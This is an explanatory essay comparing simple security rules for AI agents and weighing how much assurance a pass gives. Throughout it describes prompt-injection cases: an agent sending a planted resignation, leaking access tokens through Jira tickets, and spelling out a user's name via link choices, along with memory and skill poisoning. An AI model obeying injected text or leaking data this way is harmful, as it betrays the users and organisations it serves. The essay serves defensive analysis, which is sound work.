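# Simple Threat Heuristics for AI Agents: Real Security or False Assurance?

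## How an AI agent is attacked, and what a security rule of thumb promises

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, such as email, file storage, payments or a code interpreter, in a loop to carry out a task. To judge whether an agent's design is safe before connecting it to a company's mailboxes, security teams increasingly use a threat heuristic, a short rule that classes an agent as risky or acceptable from a few yes-or-no properties. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three similar properties. Teams say that an agent "passes" if it satisfies such a rule. How much assurance a pass gives depends on how attackers get at agents and how often the rule misclassifies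 them.

### The agent loop

Meta illustrates its rule with Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that reads new emails, searches older ones and sends replies. Such an assistant runs on a fairly simple program. The program combines the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request into one text and passes it to the model, which writes a continuation. If the continuation is a request to use a tool, for example to open the newest unread email, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. The growing text is the model's context, and an email from a stranger ends up in the same context as the user's request.

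Every round of the agent's loop gives malicious data another chance to take over the plan, according to a paper by Google's security staff that Willison (2025) discusses in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*. If the agent also keeps a memory between tasks, a planted instruction can stay there and influence later, unrelated tasks.

Developers use special tags to divide the context into roles: one for their own instructions, one for the user, others for the model's reasoning and answers, and one for whatever a tool returned. The model should treat tool text as information, never as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep these roles apart. They wrapped identical web text in each of the tags and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity which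 tag surrounded the text. Then they ran the probe on a conversation about gardening in which every word, including passages of the model's own reasoning, sat inside user tags. The probe still gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text, because their style outweighed the tag. This is a security problem because the developer controls the tags, but whoever writes an email controls its style. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

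Web developers face a similar attack called SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it is never executed. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent defence. A model has no separate place for untrusted text, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it holds privileges and an outsider who lacks them can manipulate it into using them.

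### One planted email

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker plants instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example that an automated attacker found while OpenAI was testing the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction to write to the user's chief executive and resign. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent reads the planted email and treats its instruction as one it should obey. It sends the resignation and never writes the out-of-office reply.

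The attacker needed no password and no flaw in the mail software. The agent was working in the user's own account and could send mail, so the mail system had no basis for blocking the message. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, says that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions anyone authorized. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found criminals using the idea in phishing emails aimed at human readers and their AI assistants at the same time.

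Such attacks succeed much less often than they used to. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, cites an early benchmark in which about one in four attacks on a GPT-4 agent succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models, which found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, and only 0.05% of GPT-Red's "direct" injections succeeded against it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted attacks in all 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own test, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts still succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

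Small success rates add up when an attacker can keep trying. At 0.05% per attempt, an attacker who made a thousand independent attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time. Better training may also not stop attacks that rely on false claims about context. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) discuss an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should act depends on whether the approval is real, which the agent cannot tell from the email. When they let an automated attacker refine false claims of this kind, it succeeded against an email assistant 96.7% of the time, compared with under 1% for fixed attack texts. They tested models such as GPT-5.4, and newer ones may do better, but their argument applies to any model. An agent that cannot check such claims has to either believe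 some false ones or reject some true ones.

OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A careful team therefore assumes that some injection will eventually succeed and asks what the hijacked agent could do.

### Kinds of harm, and the long way of finding them

Security engineers sort harms by the property they violate. Confidentiality means that only the right people see the data. An injected email that makes an agent forward tax documents to a stranger, another of OpenAI's examples, violates confidentiality, and engineers call this kind of data theft exfiltration. Integrity means that data and actions stay as the authorized people intended. The resignation letter is an integrity attack that steals no data. So is GPT-Red's attack on the AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office, which made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and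 cancel another customer's order. Availability means that a system and its data are there when people need them, and an instruction to delete the user's files violates it. One message can combine several of these attacks, as in Willison's sample email, which asks an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages and then delete them.

Threat modeling is a structured search of a system's design for ways to attack it. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) divides Microsoft's version into four steps. First, the analyst diagrams the outside parties, the processes, the data stores and the data flowing between them, and writes down the security assumptions. Second, the analyst matches each element of the diagram with the categories of threat that can affect it. Third, the analyst uses a catalogue to find concrete threats for each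 match and discards those that the assumptions exclude. Fourth, the analyst documents the remaining threats, which become the basis for the system's security requirements.

Microsoft's six threat categories form the acronym STRIDE. *TRACE* (2026), which surveys threat modeling methods and proposes its own, attributes STRIDE to Kohnfelder and Garg at Microsoft. Spoofing is impersonating a legitimate user or program. Tampering is illegitimately modifying data or other resources, repudiation is being able to deny having done something, and information disclosure is obtaining private information. Denial of service makes a resource unavailable to its users. Elevation of privilege gives an attacker access that the system normally restricts. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service correspond closely to integrity, confidentiality and availability. The planted email most resembles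 spoofing and elevation of privilege, because a stranger's text passes for the user's command and gains the user's permissions.

### Why teams want something shorter

Applying STRIDE to even a minimal diagram of Email-Bot means checking 31 combinations of diagram element and threat category, each with its own list of concrete threats. The diagram has two outside parties (the user and a correspondent), one process (the agent), one data store (the mailbox) and six flows, one in each direction between user and agent, agent and mailbox, and mailbox and correspondent. In STRIDE, an outside party is open to two categories of threat, a process to all six, and a store or a flow to three, which gives 4 + 6 + 3 + 18 = 31. Connecting a calendar adds a store and two flows, and therefore nine more combinations.

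Practitioners call this threat explosion, and *TRACE* lists it among STRIDE's well-documented weaknesses. *strideSEA* (2025) notes that many of the threats on a generated list do not apply to the system, but somebody has to investigate each one to find that out. An early Microsoft tool produced such a long list that users had to prune it by hand, and Scandariato and colleagues report that its successor stopped generating the list. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) cites earlier findings that this sort of analysis takes a lot of manual effort and requires both security experts and people who know the domain.

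Product teams often lack the experts and the time for threat modeling. Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007), a blog post introducing a teaching aid, acknowledges that the company asks a lot of its developers, testers and managers, to whom security terms are often new. Shostack adds in *The Trouble with Threat Modeling* that security tasks compete with everything else for a team's time. The method he described in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) was meant to be usable by non-experts. People therefore wanted shorter procedures before AI agents existed, and STRIDE was partly a response to that.

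Agents also change constantly. According to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, the threats to a component stay the same provided that the diagram is accurate and the design does not change. That assumption was reasonable for software with a long release cycle, but it is a poor one for an agent whose owner may add tools every week. Willison observes that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging tools into agents, encourages users to mix tools from different sources. A user can therefore change the design in an afternoon without telling the security team. The model changes too. OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its best production model from only four months before.

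Few teams can repeat a full analysis at that pace, but they can ask three yes-or-no questions. Even institutions that stress how hard the problem is offer brief advice. OpenAI's enterprise guide includes a checklist of first actions for security chiefs. David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, but still recommends the "attractively simple" principle that a model processing a party's information should have no more privileges than that party.

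### The rule as a test

A rule that sorts agents into risky and acceptable can make the same two kinds of error as a medical screening test. An agent is dangerous, in this sense, if an outsider who can put text in front of it can make it do harm its owner would not accept. The rule's miss rate is the share of dangerous agents it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe agents it flags. It is hard to keep both rates low, though either one alone is easy to bring to zero. For example, a rule that flags every agent misses none. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make the same point about the rules an agent applies to single actions, where a fixed prohibition blocks some legitimate requests and a fixed permission lets some attacks through.

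Let p be the share of agents that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous agents that the rule flags, and c the share of safe agents that it passes. The miss rate is then 1 − s and the false-alarm rate 1 − c. Out of all agents, a share p(1 − s) are dangerous and pass, and a share (1 − p)c are safe and pass. The chance that an agent which passed is still dangerous is therefore

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

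Here is the formula at work on 200 agents, with invented numbers: p = 0.5, s = 0.5 and c = 0.8.

| | Rule flags | Rule passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous agents | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Safe agents | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All agents | 70 | 130 | 200 |

Of the 130 agents that pass, 50 (about 38%) are dangerous, compared with 50% of all agents before screening. A pass is therefore some evidence of safety, though probably weaker evidence than most people would assume. If the rule caught 90% of dangerous agents instead of half, only 11% of those that passed would be dangerous. The starting share matters just as much. Under the original rule, an agent that passes has a 6% chance of being dangerous if one agent in ten is dangerous at the start, and a 71% chance if eight in ten are. A rule that flagged agents by coin toss (s = c = 0.5) would leave every estimate unchanged. A pass lowers the estimated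 chance of danger only if s and c add up to more than 1.

The value of s also depends on which harms the team cares about. Suppose half of the dangerous agents can leak data, and the other half cannot leak anything but might send a resignation letter. A rule that catches every agent that can leak data, and no others, has s = 1 if the team cares only about data theft and s = 0.5, the figure in the table, if it cares about both harms.

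Published error rates often measure something other than wrongly passed designs. Scandariato and colleagues count overlooked threats, so an analyst who overlooks four of the ten threats in a design has a miss rate of 40%, even though the analyst has flagged the design as dangerous.

Real security is the reduction in danger that a rule brings about. In the table, it comes from the 50 dangerous agents the rule flags, provided the team then repairs or withdraws them. False assurance is more confidence in a system that passed than the rule's miss rate justifies. If the team treats the 130 passing agents as though 5% were dangerous, when 38% are, the gap between those figures is false assurance. It causes harm when the team relaxes its supervision of agents that passed, because 50 of them are still as dangerous as before the check.

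## The main rules: what each one asks and how it reaches a verdict

The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two each list three properties, and an agent fails only if it has all three. The two rules differ in which properties they list and in what passing is supposed to guarantee.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison published the trifecta in June 2025. An agent has it when it combines three properties:

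- It has access to private data.
- It takes in untrusted content, which means that text or images under an attacker's control have some way of reaching the model.
- It can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

Willison writes that an attacker can "easily trick" such an agent into fetching the data and sending it out, and that people who assemble their own tools should avoid the combination entirely. Each property is broader than it sounds. A mailbox supplies both private data and untrusted content, because anyone can write to it. Loading an image or showing the user a link counts as external communication, because the web address can contain the stolen data. GitHub's official Model Context Protocol server supplied all three properties by itself. It could read public issues filed by strangers, read private code, and publish what it had read in a proposed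 code change.

The trifecta can be read as two claims. The necessity claim is that an attacker can steal data through prompt injection only if the agent has all three properties. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker cannot give instructions, and without an outbound channel the data cannot leave. The safety claim is that an agent lacking one of the properties is safe. The necessity claim implies that such an agent will not leak data to an attacker, provided the property is really absent. It does not rule out other harms, such as an attacker persuading the agent to delete files, which requires neither private data nor an outbound channel.

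Willison makes only the necessity claim. *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta* says that removing one of the properties is the only reliable way to prevent "that class of attacks", meaning data theft. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) states that the trifecta covers only exfiltration and that prompt injection brings "other, even nastier risks". The original post says, a little more loosely, that avoiding the combination is the only way for users to "stay safe", and a reader who remembered only that phrase could come away with the safety claim.

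ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode limits outbound network requests, so an injected instruction has trouble sending data anywhere. Willison approves of it for that reason. But according to OpenAI's description, which he quotes, an injection in a web page or an uploaded file can still affect the model's behavior and the accuracy of its answer.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta published its rule on 31 October 2025, taking as models the trifecta and a similarly named policy of the Chromium browser project. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

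- [A]: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B]: it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- [C]: it can communicate externally or change state.

Changing state means writing something, such as a file, a setting or a database record. [B] is also wider than the trifecta's private data, since Meta's diagram puts production settings and source code under [B].

A session is one continuous run with the same context window. If a task needs all three properties and the agent cannot restart with a fresh context partway through, Meta allows the task only under supervision, either by a person who approves actions or by "another reliable means of validation". An agent with all three properties can therefore still comply, but how much security this provides depends on the supervision.

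Starting a new context does not necessarily remove untrusted instructions. An early reader of Meta's post asked whether [C] covers changes to the agent's internal state, and the rule's wording does not settle this. If writing to its own memory does not count, an agent could read a stranger's instruction in one session, store it, and act on it in the next, without exceeding two properties in either session.

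Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. The security researcher Ariel Fogel still called the problem unsolved in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper Willison reviews together with Meta's rule, gives one reason to judge an agent by what it can do instead of by how well it resists attacks. The paper tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapt to the defence. These attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, though the majority had originally reported attack success near zero. Models have improved a good deal since October 2025, but published resistance figures still warrant caution.

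What does Meta claim for an agent that passes? More than Willison does, and less than safety. The stated aim is to avoid "the highest impact consequences of prompt injection", which takes in unauthorized actions as well as theft. Meta also says that following the rule reduces the severity of security risks "deterministically". The limits it states are wide:

- The rule does not protect against other threats, including the agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, spam and the help an agent might give to attackers.
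- It does not cover milder results of an injection, such as misinformation in an answer.
- A design that satisfies the rule can still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.
- The rule supplements least privilege (giving a program only the access its task needs) and does not replace it.

Mick Ayzenberg, who co-wrote the rule, said in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the site frontpage that it sets a minimum bar for security, not a sufficient level. A team that reports passing the Rule of Two as a finding that its agent is safe is therefore claiming more than the people who wrote the rule.

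### Email-Bot and three other agents

Email-Bot fails in its original form because it reads mail from strangers [A], can search the owner's inbox [B] and sends email [C]. A spammer can email it instructions to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them, and nothing in the design stops the bot from doing so. Meta offers three fixes, each named after the two properties the bot keeps.

In the [BC] version, Email-Bot processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never enters its context. The [AC] version has no access to sensitive data or systems, for instance because it runs in a test environment. An injection can reach it but, in Meta's words, has "no meaningful impact". The [AB] version reads everything but can send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

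Only the [AB] version is still very useful as an inbox assistant. The [BC] version cannot summarise mail from people its owner doesn't already know, and the [AC] version has no real inbox to manage. The [AB] version can still send email, because a team may count [C] as absent once it has put a control on it. An agent's letters therefore depend on its controls as much as its tools.

Meta says an attacker might use Email-Bot to steal private email or to send phishing messages to the owner's friends. Limiting the bot to a list of trusted recipients stops the attacker from receiving the inbox, but it doesn't stop the phishing if the friends are on the list. The design still counts as [AB] and passes. Checking each draft could stop both attacks, so two designs with the same label can differ in what they prevent.

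Meta's other three examples each give up a different property:

| Agent | What it needs | What Meta restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant [AB] | Web search; the user's private details for bookings | A person confirms every reservation or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that trusted sources return, never ones it has constructed |
| Browsing research assistant [AC] | Reading arbitrary sites; filling in forms there | The browser runs in a sandbox without saved logins, and the agent gets little private information beyond the user's request |
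| Internal coding agent [BC] | Access to some production systems; permission to change them | A filter admits data according to who wrote it, and people review wrongly blocked items |

The restriction on web addresses in the travel example addresses the trifecta's concern about links, because an agent allowed to construct an address can put a passport number in it. Meta's rule does not cover the risk that the coding agent damages production through its own error, without an attacker.

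Meta also allows an agent to move from one pair of properties to another within a session. It might begin as [AC], browse the internet, and then make a one-way switch that gives it access to internal systems and disables communication. The agent has then had all three properties over the session, so counting them is a shortcut for Meta's underlying test, which is whether an attack can complete the path from [A] through [B] to [C]. Meta mentions only disabling communication in this example, but the switch must also remove write access, because an agent that has read the open internet and can still write to internal systems has a complete path.

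### The dispute over [A] plus [C]

Willison at first liked the Rule of Two "a lot" because it added state change to the properties and so covered attacks that use an agent's other tools. The trifecta had covered only data theft. He then updated the same post with an objection. Meta's diagram showed the properties as three overlapping circles and marked every overlap of two as "safe", including the one between untrustworthy inputs and state change. Willison pointed out that this pair can do harm even when the agent has no access to private data or systems, and that making an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

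Ayzenberg replied that [B] covers access to any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without [B] may still write and communicate, but only with systems that do not matter for its user's security, as in a tight sandbox cut off from production. Meta also changed the label on the diagram's overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk", according to Willison's post, which keeps a copy of the original. On frontpage's copy of the discussion, Ayzenberg calls the complaints about the old label "100% valid".

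The reply repairs the logic but makes the rule less useful. For example, a support agent might read tickets from strangers and be able to send an announcement to every customer, but have no access to the customers' addresses or any private record. A team that takes [B] to mean private data will label this agent [AC] and pass it. On Ayzenberg's reading, the mailing system is sensitive, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. To conclude that [B] is absent, the team must first work out that nothing the agent can touch matters much, and the rule adds little because this is the hard part of the assessment.

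The wider meaning of [B] is also easy to lose when people restate the rule. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), a paper on running teams of agents on a secure operating-system kernel, appeared a year after the exchange and paraphrases [B] as being able to reach private data, leaving out sensitive systems. Someone who learned the rule from that paraphrase would conclude that the support agent passes.

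Even on the wider reading, Ayzenberg's definition concerns security outcomes for the agent's own user. Meta's browsing assistant has no logins and little private data, but it can fill in forms on any website. A page with injected instructions might make it post spam on other people's sites, which would harm the site owners but not its user.

Readers in the discussion proposed other repairs. One suggested keeping the trifecta's properties and also forbidding agents from combining state change with external communication. Another suggested renaming the "safe" overlaps "danger" and giving the centre a stronger label. A third preferred information-flow tracking, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and blocks actions based on the labels of the data that reaches them, and asked what the Rule of Two added to it. Willison answered that the rule was a step forward "purely as a communication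 tool". Willison praised it much more strongly at the end of the post, as the best practical advice for building secure agents at a time when no defence against injection is dependable. The two statements are compatible, since the best available advice can still be too unreliable to certify anything, but only the weaker statement helps much in judging how much assurance a pass gives.

### A rule with two properties

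Andrew Bullen, who leads AI security at the payments company Stripe, has proposed a separate rule for the disputed pair. He presented it on 4 March 2026 at [un]prompted, an AI security conference, and Handelman (2026), in *[un]prompted 2026* links to the recording. *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta* (Bullen, 2026), an abstract for a later conference, describes the general approach as containment, which means keeping the damage small if an injection succeeds. The fullest written account is *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta (Without Ruining Your Agents)* (2026), a third party's notes on the slides and transcript.

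An agent is dangerous under this rule if it takes in untrusted content and can take a sensitive action. Bullen called this pair the "lethal bifecta". *Lethal Bifecta*, an entry in the same set of notes, explains why two properties are enough. Stealing data requires getting the agent to read it and then send it, but an attacker who wants to cause damage only needs to use the agent's privileges.

When an agent has both properties, Bullen's remedy is for a person to review each sensitive action, while other tool calls go ahead without review. This depends on what counts as "sensitive", a word Bullen called "very load-bearing". Stripe's rule of thumb is that an action is sensitive if it writes to a production system, communicates broadly or sends a message. Stripe's developers record such facts for each tool, such as whether its writes affect production, and software uses these records to decide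 whether to ask for review. According to Bullen, this did not yet work in March 2026 for agents that write their own code and call internal services directly rather than through a declared tool.

The two-property rule immediately gives the right answer for the support agent, because messaging every customer is a sensitive action regardless of what the agent can read. Applying it requires much the same judgement as Ayzenberg's reading of [B], but about one tool at a time. "Does this tool write to production?" seems harder to misread than "Does this agent have access to anything that matters?", though nobody in this exchange tested which question teams answer more accurately.

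Stripe uses the two-property rule alongside the trifecta. If an agent has private data and untrusted content, Stripe cuts off its external communication. Bullen chose that property because it is the only one the company can do without. Agents need the data, and much of their usefulness comes from handling whatever people give them. *Lethal Bifecta* points out that neither control can replace the other. Reviewing sensitive actions would miss an inconspicuous web request containing stolen data, and an agent whose outbound traffic is blocked can still make a destructive write to the company's own database.

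### All eight combinations

Three yes-or-no properties give eight possible types of agent. In the table, "flags" means the rule calls for a change to the design or for supervision.

| Properties | Example | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Two-property rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Does arithmetic for its user | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| [A] | Translates web text that its user pastes in | Passes | Passes | Passes |
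| [B] | Answers questions from a company's own contracts | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| [C] | Posts a daily reminder on a public page | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| [AB] | Meta's travel assistant | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| [AC] | Meta's browsing assistant | Passes | Passes | Flags if an action is sensitive |
| [BC] | Meta's coding agent | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| [ABC] | The original Email-Bot | Flags if private data can leave | Flags | Flags if an action is sensitive |

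The conditions in the last row are there because Meta's letters are wider than the trifecta's properties. Write U for untrusted content, P for private data, M for access to a sensitive system, E for external communication, W for changing state and X for a sensitive action. The rules then flag an agent under these conditions:

Lethal trifecta: U and P and E

Rule of Two: U and (P or M) and (E or W)

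Two-property rule: U and X

If the team labels an agent the same way for both rules, the Rule of Two flags every agent that the trifecta flags, because P satisfies one bracket of the Rule of Two's condition and E the other. It also flags agents that the trifecta passes, such as one that reads strangers' bug reports and can overwrite production settings but cannot send anything out (U, M and W).

The dispute about [B] determines whether the Rule of Two also catches everything the two-property rule catches. The Rule of Two does if every sensitive action involves a sensitive system or private data. But Bullen counts sending a message as sensitive, and an agent can message strangers without using a sensitive system or private data. Meta's browsing assistant might therefore fail the two-property rule if submitting a form counts as sending a message.

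The Rule of Two also flags some fairly harmless agents. An assistant that reads all of its owner's mail but can only add colored labels to it has U, P and W. Nobody can steal data through it, and few people would call labeling a sensitive action, so the trifecta and the two-property rule both pass it. The Rule of Two therefore misses fewer dangerous agents than the trifecta but raises more false alarms. Meta's post and Willison's support their rules with arguments and examples, but neither measures this tradeoff or counts the dangerous agents that would pass.

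The Rule of Two passes seven of the eight rows, but it may be less lenient in practice because real agents are not spread evenly across them. A commenter on frontpage asked whether most of the value of language models for the general public requires all three properties. If so, the agents people most want fail the rule, and most of a team's passes will come from restricting agents that started with all three.

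### A longer list: the OWASP Top 10

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) says that more than 100 experts contributed, and describes the list as a "clear starting point" for reducing risk. The ten entries are categories of failure. The table below condenses the definitions in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, and its last column compares each entry with the wording of the Rule of Two.

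| Entry | What it covers | Does the Rule of Two ask about it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal hijack | Injected instructions or poisoned content redirect the agent | Yes, through [A] |
| 2. Tool misuse | Unsafe use of legitimate tools | Partly: [C] asks what tools can do, not how the agent may combine them |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Misuse of inherited credentials or delegated trust | Partly: [B] asks whether there is sensitive access, not how much |
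| 4. Supply chain | Tampered tools, plugins or third-party agents | Only if the team counts them as untrusted inputs |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Code the agent writes or invokes runs in unintended ways | Partly, where the code changes state |
| 6. Memory poisoning | Corrupted stored context skews later actions | Only within one session |
| 7. Insecure communication between agents | Spoofed or altered messages | Only if other agents count as untrusted |
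| 8. Cascading failures | One fault spreads across agents and systems | No |
| 9. Exploited human trust | People approve harmful actions or reveal secrets | No, though supervision depends on it |
| 10. Rogue agents | Drift or compromise leads to harm beyond the agent's intended scope | No |

The ninth entry in OWASP's list is the exploitation of human supervisors. This bears directly on Meta's rule, which accepts an agent with all three properties only if a human supervises it. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes confident, polished explanations that misled people into approving harmful actions.

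Sotiropoulos and his co-authors, who led the work on the list, say they designed the entries in response to real incidents, and they name one for most entries. For goal hijack, they name EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. The list therefore reflects real attacks, but mostly those people had noticed by late 2025. The entries also overlap, so the ten entries do not provide ten separate protections. For example, the email that made OpenAI's test agent resign on its user's behalf would count as goal hijack, tool misuse and arguably privilege abuse.

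The bigger difference from the short rules is that the list doesn't produce a verdict. It sets no limit on how many of the ten risks an agent may run, and no standard for how well a team must control each one. A team that works through all ten must still decide for itself whether to connect the agent to the company's mailboxes. The Rule of Two does produce a verdict, after three questions, but those questions plainly cover only one of the ten entries, goal hijack.

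## Labelling the parts of an agent, and why agents that pass alone can fail together

Two teams can apply the Rule of Two to the same agent and reach opposite conclusions. Before counting properties, each team must label the agent's inputs as trusted or untrusted, its data as private or not, and its tools as able or unable to communicate or change state. Many labels are obvious. The open web is untrusted, and a payroll database is private. Others depend on how a neighbouring system works or who else can write to it, and one wrong label can turn a fail into a pass.

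### Trusted senders, internal tickets and stored memory

Meta's [BC] version of Email-Bot trusts mail from close friends, but an email from a sender labelled as trusted can still contain an attack. Someone can hijack a friend's account, or the friend can forward a stranger's message without reading all of it. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* tests the first possibility. Its attack email comes from a supplier's usual address, as it would if someone had hijacked the account, so a filter on senders would let it through. The email also carries a genuine invoice for a genuine order.

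Internal tickets are even harder to label. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes an August 2025 attack by the security company Zenity Labs on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Companies often connect Zendesk, a customer support tool, to Jira, where developers track their work, so that a customer's email automatically becomes a Jira ticket. In its ticket, Zenity asked the reader to find a "rotten apple" in the company's code, described so that it matched an access token, and to look up a web address containing it. When a developer asked Cursor to look at the ticket, the agent at least sometimes sent the token to the attacker. A team labelling this agent would see a connection to Jira, an internal tool behind a login, and could easily label it "trusted". Cursor advised connecting only to servers that access trusted content, but that does little to help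 a team that already thinks Jira's content is trusted.

A month later Noma Security reported a similar problem in Salesforce. Companies put a form on their website, and whatever a visitor types into it becomes a sales record. Noma's entry contained instructions that made Salesforce's agent collect the email addresses of other sales leads when an employee asked about the record. The customer database was both private data and untrusted content, but a team listing its data sources one per line might well label it only as private data.

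A safer test is to call a source untrusted if an outsider could have put any text into it, by any route. This test would have caught both cases. It also classes most ticket trackers, customer databases, shared calendars and inboxes as untrusted, so many agents that a team had labelled [BC] become [ABC] and need supervision. The stricter test lowers the rule's miss rate and raises its false-alarm rate.

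An agent's stored memory looks trustworthy because the agent wrote it, but the agent may have been following an attacker's instructions when it did. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of malicious skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that users install to teach an agent a task. In one of its ten attack methods, the skill writes configuration or other saved state that the agent later trusts. To label each memory entry correctly, a team would need to know what the agent had read before writing it, which information-flow tracking records.

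### Links, images and replies

The third property, external communication, also has hard cases. Willison's rule counts images and links. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, so an attacker who gets an agent to add a password to the end of an address can get the password by reading the log.

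A link in an agent's reply can leak data as soon as the reply arrives, even if nobody clicks it. Chat apps such as Telegram and Slack show previews of links in messages, and PromptArmor, a security company, points out that fetching a preview makes the same kind of request as clicking. An agent that can only reply to its own user can therefore still communicate externally if the app previews links. The right label depends on the app that displays the reply, which the agent's developer may not control.

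Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval only to the user's own inbox, which sounds safe. In May 2026 Willison reported that these messages could contain images hosted elsewhere, so opening a message sent a request to an outside server. The agent could also get download links to the user's OneDrive files, and these links required no further login. A prompt injection could leak the links through these requests, and the attacker could then download the files.

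A tool that only reads web pages can still send data through its choice of pages. Almost anyone labelling Claude's fetching tool by its function would have called it read-only. The tool could not open addresses that the model had made up, which blocked the usual trick of attaching data to an address, but it could follow links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul exploited this with a website that had a link for each letter of the alphabet. The site told Claude to navigate to the user's profile letter by letter, so the sequence of pages Claude requested spelled out the user's name. Paul also extracted the user's home city and employer. Each choice among 26 links reveals at most about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26), which is slow but enough to extract something as short as a name. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

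### Labels based on descriptions

Teams often have to label a tool from its description, without having seen it run. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) did this for 12,230 tools from 1,360 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that supply tools to agents. A language model read each description and judged whether the tool could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out, which are roughly the properties in the lethal trifecta. Three people checked the results, and the process flagged 5,666 tools. The researchers then ran the flagged tools in Cursor and confirmed only 1,062 of them, or 19%.

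The other 81% may still have been labelled correctly. About 30% of the servers required accounts or tokens that were hard to obtain, others needed elaborate software around them, and several did not run reliably. A tool that fails in a laboratory may work for a company that installs it properly. The study shows that descriptions and observed behaviour give very different counts, but not which is more accurate.

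The human reviewers also disagreed at times. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.72, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is good by research standards, but the reviewers shared one set of definitions. Separate companies working from a blog post would probably agree less.

Descriptions can also leave things out. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 followed the instructions in 39 published skills and ran 144 commands. Only two appeared word for word in the skill's document. More importantly for labelling, 50 commands (34.7%) had a kind of effect that appeared in none of the document's code blocks, so a reviewer who had read the document carefully would still not have anticipated them.

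All 50 fell into the catch-all category of generic shell commands, and Taneja and Weber stress that none was more severe than what the document contained. This is reassuring only if the software that sorted the commands can recognise a severe one. It looks at one command at a time, and when they tested it on three cases that split a download and its execution into separate commands, it recognised none of them. Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, the company whose runtime control they were evaluating, though they report its failures in unusual detail. They also chose skills whose documents contained at least one specific kind of effect, so the 34.7% does not describe skills in general.

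Could a team rely on a scanner's verdict instead? Zhuang and colleagues ran several scanners on the skills in their benchmark, which has 91 malicious tasks and 50 benign ones:

| Scanner | Malicious tasks flagged (of 91) | Benign tasks flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |
| Best outside scanner | 50 | 4 |
| The researchers' own language-model judge | 80 | 2 |

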